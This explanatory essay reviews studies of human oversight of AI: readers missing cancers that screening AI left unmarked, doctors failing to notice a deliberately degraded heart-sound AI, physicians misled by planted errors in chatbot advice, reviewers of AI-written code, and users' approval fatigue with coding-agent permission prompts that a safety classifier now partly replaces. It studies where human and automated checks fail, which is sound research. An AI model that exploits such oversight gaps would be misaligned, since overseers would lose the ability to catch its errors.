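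The British screening readers were at least as experienced as the mammography experiment's top group, yet they still lost a large share of their detections when the AI left a cancer unmarked. Experience may help more with errors of commission than with errors of omission. A mark gives an expert something specific to judge, so a neuroradiologist can recognise a marked loop as harmless. When there is no mark, expertise helps only if the expert keeps searching as before. The training in Skitka's experiment likewise reduced only errors of commission. None of these radiology studies compared novices and experts on both kinds of error, so this remains a conjecture.

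### The screening trials

Trials in actual screening programmes reflect the benefits of AI as well as its errors. The largest randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group required 44% less reading work. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 29% more than the 5.0 per 1,000 in the standard group.

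*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University describes this as 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial established that AI support was not worse by more than its preset limit of 20%, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

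Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, but that the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the 76 extra cancers would presumably have surfaced after more than two years, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them still raises sensitivity, so the sensitivity figures call for some caution. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have needed treatment.

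The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Results from elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark's programme, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study randomised the women, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

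The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept automation bias out of the initial readings by hiding the AI's result from the radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI can therefore help find cancers even when radiologists don't see its result while reading.

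### How misleading suggestions and better results fit together

Suppose that 100 women have breast cancer, and that the AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10. If readers respond to the missed cancers as the British readers did, they will find about four of the 10 instead of seven. If correct marks raise their detection of the other 90 from 75% to 85%, they will find nine more. The programme then finds six more cancers overall, even though the AI's errors cause readers to miss three that they would otherwise have found. *The message matters* describes the same two effects in earlier experiments with computer prompts, where readers missed fewer cancers when the prompts were correct and more when the prompts failed than they did with no aid.

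Whether the AI improves detection overall depends on how many cancers it marks. When radiologists' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses, an AI that marks 90% of cancers improves overall detection only if its marks raise the rate on those cancers by more than 3.6 points. An AI that marks 80% needs a gain of more than eight points. In the British test set, where the researchers had deliberately included many AI failures, the AI marked 26 of 40 cancers and would have needed a gain of more than 17 points.

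The MASAI procedure also assigns a second radiologist only to the cases that the AI scores as high-risk. A cancer that the AI scores as low-risk gets one reader instead of two, and that reader may see no AI mark on it. The interval cancer results set an upper limit on the total harm from such cases, but they can't show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists would have found without it.

A screening programme can therefore improve even if its radiologists rarely catch the AI's errors, because much of the gain may come from the AI catching theirs. That gain is absent when a person's only job is to stop the AI's mistakes. The British readers found 39% of unmarked cancers, which is a closer guide to how well such a person would do than the trial's sensitivity of 80.5%, although it comes from only 14 selected cases.

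## Physicians whose diagnostic AI became unreliable

The radiology experiments tested how people handle individual wrong suggestions. An AI system in daily use can also deteriorate because of a technical fault, bad inputs, a cyberattack or a gradual change in the data it receives. Its overseers then have to notice the deterioration as well as catch the errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors could do both.

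### Forty heart sounds

Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with an AI's answer to help them. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, and 11 were experienced doctors. The instructions stated that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

The researchers edited the AI's answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

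In the study's AI-first group, participants read a short note about the patient, saw the AI's answer, listened to the recording, and then gave their own answer and their confidence in it. In the cognitive forcing group, participants read the note, listened to the recording, and gave their answer and confidence before seeing the AI's answer. They could then replay the recording and change their answer. The researchers predicted that this group would catch more of the AI's errors.

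Across both groups, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected 58% of its wrong answers on average, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The forced group first answered without the AI, and the accuracy of those answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness, harder recordings or the mismatched displays probably don't explain the decline. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the AI than people did without it. They still did better than the AI, though one correct answer is enough for that when the AI gets everything wrong.

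### Noticing the decline

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so. Average trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Varying reliability had kept people alert in the flight simulator, but a steady decline did not do so here.

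Participants could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of recordings correctly and makes errors independently of the AI. The two will disagree on about three recordings in ten when the AI is 90% reliable, four or five at 60%, five at 50%, and seven or eight when the AI is always wrong. The drop from 90% to 60% is easy to miss because chance alone can shift the count by one or two. The drop from 50% to zero should be noticeable, but a doctor who keeps disagreeing with the AI may conclude that their own accuracy is falling.

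In the forced group, confidence in the first answers fell even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement rather than the AI's. Their report that confidence declined faster than trust is less convincing, because by the last block confidence after seeing the AI's answer had fallen by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37. Trust ratings varied much more between participants, so a decline in trust would take longer to reach statistical significance.

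Telling the physicians how often the AI was wrong, rather than how often it was right, might have helped a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute presented the same figure as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, and found that stressing the risk was better at reducing the influence of the AI's mistakes. But "wrong 4% of the time" would also have been badly out of date by the second block. Hospitals also cannot assume that doctors will correct such a figure from experience. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

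Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers also watch for malfunctions, using tools that track shifts in the data across many patients. A simple tool that tracked only how often the AI labelled recordings abnormal would have missed this malfunction. The AI did so six times in the first block, seven in the second, six in the third and five in the last, even as its accuracy fell sharply. A hospital that pooled disagreements between the AI and many doctors would have had a better chance of noticing. This requires doctors to record their own answers first, which is a reason to ask for those answers even if doing so doesn't help the individual doctor.

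### Judging first did not help

In the last block, the forced group classified 52% of the recordings correctly and the AI-first group 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The forced group was also no better at noticing the decline. Eight of its 24 members reported it when asked, compared with ten of the 24 in the AI-first group.

The difference in accuracy is uncertain. With 24 people in each group and the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in the forced group's favour to 27 points against it. The paper's significant result (p = 0.037) is for how the gap between the groups changed over the four blocks. Averaged over all four, the groups did about equally well. The data therefore don't establish that forcing made people worse at catching errors, but they are hard to reconcile with a large benefit in the last block, where participants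 needed it most.

If the harm is real, the design of the last block may explain it. There were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every incorrect one. Changing an answer to match the AI could therefore only turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yet changing would have seemed sensible to a doctor who believed the briefing, since an AI that is right 96% of the time will usually be right when it disagrees with a less accurate doctor. Forcing made each disagreement explicit, so the forced group may have felt corrected more often.

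The order of events might also explain the result. The AI-first group heard the recording of the patient's heart after seeing the AI's answer, so the recording was their last new evidence, while the forced group's was the AI's answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations from each other or from chance.

### The earlier success with meals

Much of the optimism about cognitive forcing comes from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

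The experiment used three kinds of forcing. Some participants answered first and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison conditions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Followed the AI | Made a different error | Chose correctly |
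|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown at once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | not applicable | not applicable | 49% |

Even with forcing, people did far worse on these questions than those who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56% without it). The forced participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%, so under-reliance partly offset their gain in catching errors. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than the other two.

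The two studies' main results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks are so different. A lay person can look at the plate and see the ingredient the AI missed, whereas a doctor who doubts the AI about a heart murmur has to listen again and may be no surer afterwards. The meal AI's reliability also stayed the same throughout, so participants did not have to detect a change. More medical expertise evidently did not make up for the harder task. Feedback doesn't seem to explain the difference, since neither paper describes telling participants the right answer after each item.

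*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking an AI's assessment of a heart sound means interpreting the sound oneself, which takes as much effort as doing the task alone.

Motivation also affects how well forcing works. Buçinca and colleagues found that it mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

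### Other tests of judging first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians who saw a mostly correct AI's opinion before giving their own answer with physicians who saw it afterwards. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a large language model. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's help improved results in either order, as the second group had scored 75% before seeing its opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). One author works at Microsoft, which sells AI products, but blinded physicians scored the answers.

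In the trial, physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The system's instructions called for an independent analysis first, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced that analysis, which would make it less useful as a second opinion. Physicians could not have influenced the AI's answers about the heart sounds, because the researchers had fixed those answers in advance.

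*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes evidence in favour of judging first. Both physicians and lay people deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. This is compatible with Everett and colleagues' result, since more deference to a good adviser can raise accuracy, though deference becomes dangerous when the adviser is wrong.

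Physicians who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified images alone and then again with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who used the same procedure corrected 384 of their initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases, so more scepticism would probably have made them less accurate.

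Having physicians make their own assessment before consulting AI may be more popular than its results warrant. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in a fictional consultation did this. Doctors can also be overconfident about such safeguards. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave some physicians a debiasing exercise for a diagnosis made without AI. The physicians believed it worked, but it did not improve their accuracy.

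Cognitive forcing doesn't always require people to answer first. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, in one study of 264 people finding shortest paths and another of 210 people correcting text. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but as with the meals, participants could check the answer on the page.

### Language-model advice with planted errors

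Unlike a heart-sound classifier, which gives a one-word answer, a language model can produce a fluent medical argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians respond to such errors. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

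Half the physicians had access to the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

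Physicians given the unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These averages cover all six cases, including three without planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

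Automation bias may not account for all of that loss. The trial had no group without AI, so the loss also includes whatever the physicians would have gained from good advice on the same cases. In the American trial, good advice added 7 to 10 points. If it added as much in Pakistan, its absence would account for at most about a third of the loss, and the wrong advice for the rest. The training may have reduced the damage, but the trial couldn't test this because every physician had received it.

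Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether a model's fluent language makes automation bias worse. The quality of the advice does matter. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain.

A later trial had more success by attaching a warning to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, marked with a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived these ratings from three language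 models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The ratings gave physicians a second source of evidence about each answer, which the heart-sound participants lacked. But researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three checking models to make the same ones. A mistake that language models tend to share could get a green light, leaving physicians with two automated sources supporting the wrong answer.

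## Developers reviewing code with AI help

Most software teams have someone other than the author read a change before it becomes part of the program. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines it adds and removes, and automated tests usually run on it. A reviewer comments on particular lines, asks for revisions or approves the change, and someone then merges it into the shared code. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the practice back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, which he reported could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Today's reviews are lighter and faster, and they also spread knowledge of the code through a team.

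In code review, AI may have written the change, commented on it before the reviewer starts, or both. When AI has commented first, much as screening software marks a mammogram, the reviewer has to judge its comments and find any problems they miss.

### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how developers review code when an AI comments on it first. They had 29 developers with industry experience review small Java or Python programs, such as a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers planted 48 issues across 12 programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, and roughly a quarter to a third made it do the wrong thing, a mix close to that in ordinary reviews.

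Each developer did up to three reviews, each under a different condition. In one, they had no AI help. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4 at the time, and they could keep, edit or delete its comments. To simulate a perfect tool in the third condition, the researchers listed every planted issue themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase the list, and told the developers that the review was automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews.

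| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's help made the reviews longer, but reviewers did not find more of the planted issues. The additional issues it raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at 1.6 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues, though their ratings agreed only moderately. ChatGPT also missed a serious bug that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

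The reviewers also seem to have missed most of the issues that ChatGPT left out. Its reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average, and reviewers who used them finished with about 50%, so they apparently found only about one in seven of the issues it missed. Developers working alone found about half of all planted issues. At that rate, those with ChatGPT's review would have found half of the remaining 58% and reached 71%. The one-in-seven estimate is rough, because it mixes a mean with a median and assumes that reviewers kept every correct comment. The issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. Still, the pattern resembles that of the British mammogram readers, who found far fewer cancers when the AI had left them unmarked.

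Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments mostly kept to the places it had pointed out. In one program, three of them raised only three issues at locations that the others had not commented on, compared with eight for three people working alone. When a team assigns two reviewers to a change, the second therefore adds less if both start from the same list. However, the counts do not show where people looked, because a reviewer can read a line carefully without commenting on it.

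The experiment had too few reviews to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The published standard error implies that ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant either. Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but this is weak evidence of over-reliance because the researchers planted no false comments for them to reject.

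Tufano and colleagues recommend consulting the AI's review only after finishing one's own. They did not test this order, and judging first did not help the physicians listening to heart sounds. The case for searching first is better in code review, because reviewers can add the AI's list to their own. Their independent search therefore has value even if it does not improve their judgement of the AI's comments. But existing comments can also direct attention usefully. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which seeing other reviewers' comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

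### AI reviewers in everyday use

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a tool that flags more of the serious issues would bring reviewers closer to the "perfect" condition, but more recent products still miss some. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), Amro and Alalfi gave the tool code with known vulnerabilities to review. It frequently missed critical ones such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands through an input field, and commented mainly on style and typing errors. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time.

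*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from people. This is lower than the 89% in the experiment partly because adopting a suggestion means changing the program, whereas leaving a comment in a review takes no effort. We can't tell from the adoption rate alone whether it reflects good judgement, under-reliance or poor suggestions.

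The most favourable result on speed comes from a company that tested its own tool. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers at the Indian company Tata 1mg, in which review times were significantly shorter with the company's AI reviewer. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 23% less time per pull request and 40% less per line of code. Reviews may have become shorter because the tool did useful work or because people checked less, so the time saved is not evidence of quality.

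### Judging code that an AI wrote

Someone reviewing AI-written code may accept it because it looks right, even though they have no list of comments to follow. Some researchers have proposed reducing the work by having people check short assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, such as when a list that should be sorted is not.

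Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed each of 86 Python programmers ten functions, each with an assertion from a language model, and asked whether the assertion described the function correctly. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. A plausible but wrong assertion for it did not remove repeats, so it would have rejected a correct answer whenever the first list contained an item twice.

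The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, giving a false rejection rate of 26% and a catch rate of 49%. They did better than random guessing, which would reject correct and incorrect assertions equally often, but they still missed about half of the errors. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases, so it did not indicate which judgements to doubt.

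Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and to higher confidence than no explanation (4.25 versus 3.99). In a smaller study, ten developers thought aloud while doing the task. They often checked each part of an assertion against the function's description, a method that can miss errors when a condition sounds right but the code implements it incorrectly.

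The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so participants may have missed some errors because logic is hard to read rather than because they deferred to AI. Assertions are also much shorter than typical code changes, and reviewers of a whole change would have tests and colleagues to help them.

### What an AI label does to the reviewer

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code by changing only the label. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code. Some participants saw a highlighted header that attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them.

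Participants looked longer at the AI-labelled passages, up to 60% longer for a complex 25-line passage. Their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length as before, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they read it no more thoroughly. Many had said that they reviewed AI-labelled code more carefully. One test manager reported paying little attention to such code unless there was time to spare, but spent more time on it than on the unlabelled code. The highlighting may have drawn people's eyes regardless of the label's wording.

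In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments reviewers left. Nearly all of the reviewers used AI to write code themselves. In an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Most of the 2026 study's researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. The team did not check whether every participant had noticed the note about AI use.

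Reviewers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its author was labeled a principal engineer rather than an engineer at the lowest level. They could therefore judge an AI's mistake less critically when a senior colleague submits it. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This safeguard would be weaker if the people who review senior engineers' own AI-assisted work are inclined to trust it.

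### Security flaws and misplaced confidence

In a well-known study, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those who had an assistant based on an early OpenAI code model wrote less secure code than those without it and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) takes this finding as its premise. Participants with security experience in Perry's study were less inclined to trust the assistant's output.

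Other experiments from the same period had different results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 58 students in which AI raised the rate of security bugs by no more than 10%. In another, with 25 students and professionals, access to GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problem and made no difference on the easier one.

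Jost and colleagues' own experiment is larger and more recent. They had 159 developers, including freelancers, build part of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The security of the code did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small one. Perry and colleagues' result should therefore not be treated as a general finding about today's assistants.

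The overconfidence may not be specific to AI either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced a fully secure solution to either of two tasks, with or without AI, yet most believed they had. On one task, three people without AI and one with it recognised that their code was insecure. On the other, five without AI and two with it did. The AI users recognised it less often, but the counts are too small for a firm conclusion.

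All of these people were writing code, not reviewing it. They had to decide which of the assistant's suggestions to accept, but the security of the finished program depends on both the quality of the suggestions and how well people caught the bad ones. An experiment by Oh and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues also describe, comes closer to separating the two. Some of its 30 professional developers used an assistant that researchers had tampered with to make it suggest insecure code. Those developers were more likely to write insecure programs, so they missed at least some of the planted flaws.

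### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI multiplies the number of changes, whereas reviewers in experiments get a few changes and enough time to read them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

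Active developers authored 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase was part of a company-wide trend, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the increase due to AI use is 1.46 times. Because the number of developers also grew, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

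The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table below applies the human review figures to the growth in volume, with the earlier total set to 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
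| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but far too few to keep up. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that they couldn't read any more changes in detail. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, however, since a reviewer may read a good change closely and find nothing wrong.

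Reviewers do not seem to have checked changes less carefully because an AI wrote them. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The pressure on reviewers came from the volume of changes and affected reviews of human-written changes too.

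Studies of other projects have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use typically differed by 8 percentage points, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whoever wrote it. Projects that do skip reviews skip them for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which seems to reflect a judgement about risk.

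Fast merging is also a poor sign of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's on average, although those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. The merges may be faster because the agents got smaller and better-defined tasks.

### Why flat revert rates settle little

The company's output rose without an obvious fall in quality. The merge rate and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change both stayed roughly flat, though the merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

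This is what one would expect if review had remained adequate. The AI reviewers may have caught defects that people no longer had time to find, or the newer models may have written better code. But a revert happens only if a defect gets through review and someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change rather than write a fix.

The revert rate can stay the same even when reviewers miss more defects. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes are defective. Reviewers catch 20, and people later notice 10 of the other 20 and revert half of those, which makes five reverts. If reviewers instead catch only 10, and people notice a third of the remaining 30 because they understand the code less well, reverting half still makes five reverts, but the number of unnoticed defects doubles from 10 to 20. These numbers are invented, but some defects, such as security flaws, can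 easily stay hidden until someone exploits them.

The merge rate is even less informative, because it would stay high if reviewers approved everything. He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and say they cannot rule out hidden costs. The result may also depend on which tools a company uses. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found that, on several measures, quality and maintenance differed more between AI agents than between agents and people.

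### Thinner evidence than in medicine

The evidence on overseers is weaker for code than for medical images. The British mammography study measured how often people caught cancers that the AI missed, with and without the AI. The nearest equivalent for code is a rough estimate of one in seven, from Tufano and colleagues' 24 reviews. Other experiments planted bugs but didn't score whether people found them. Khojah and colleagues told participants that they would not assess detection, and Butler and colleagues analysed ratings and the number of comments.

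Much of the remaining evidence comes from developers' own accounts of how they review code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that little is known about whether people approve AI-written and human-written changes differently, and investigates this with a questionnaire. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also surveyed reviewers, but it always asked about human-written changes first, which may have influenced the answers about AI. The eye-tracking results give reason to treat such self-reports with caution.

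None of these code-review studies matches the randomised Swedish screening trial, which counted interval cancers. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and are found, whatever the radiologist thought at the time. A software company has no such count of the defects its reviewers missed unless it looks for them.

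## Approving a coding agent's commands

Someone supervising a coding agent may have less room for error than a code reviewer, who can send a faulty change back before it does any harm. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and some commands are impossible to undo, such as one that sends a password to an outside server. Many agents therefore use permission prompts, which are requests for a person's approval before the agent acts. The prompt usually shows the command, and the user can approve it, reject it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

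Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks proposed actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change largely with data on how badly people use permission prompts.

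### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

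A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are probably harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful. A careful user who rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones by mistake, approves 97% of the commands. A user who rejects 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but will usually catch none of the 10 harmful ones.

The comparison with plans also doesn't show how many commands users should have rejected. The 39% shows that users are willing to object, but people can want a different plan for many reasons, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

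Some users also approve freely because they supervise the agent in other ways. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result at the end. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 82% were more willing to approve a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's own usage research, experienced users let more actions run without individual approval but also interrupted the agent more often.

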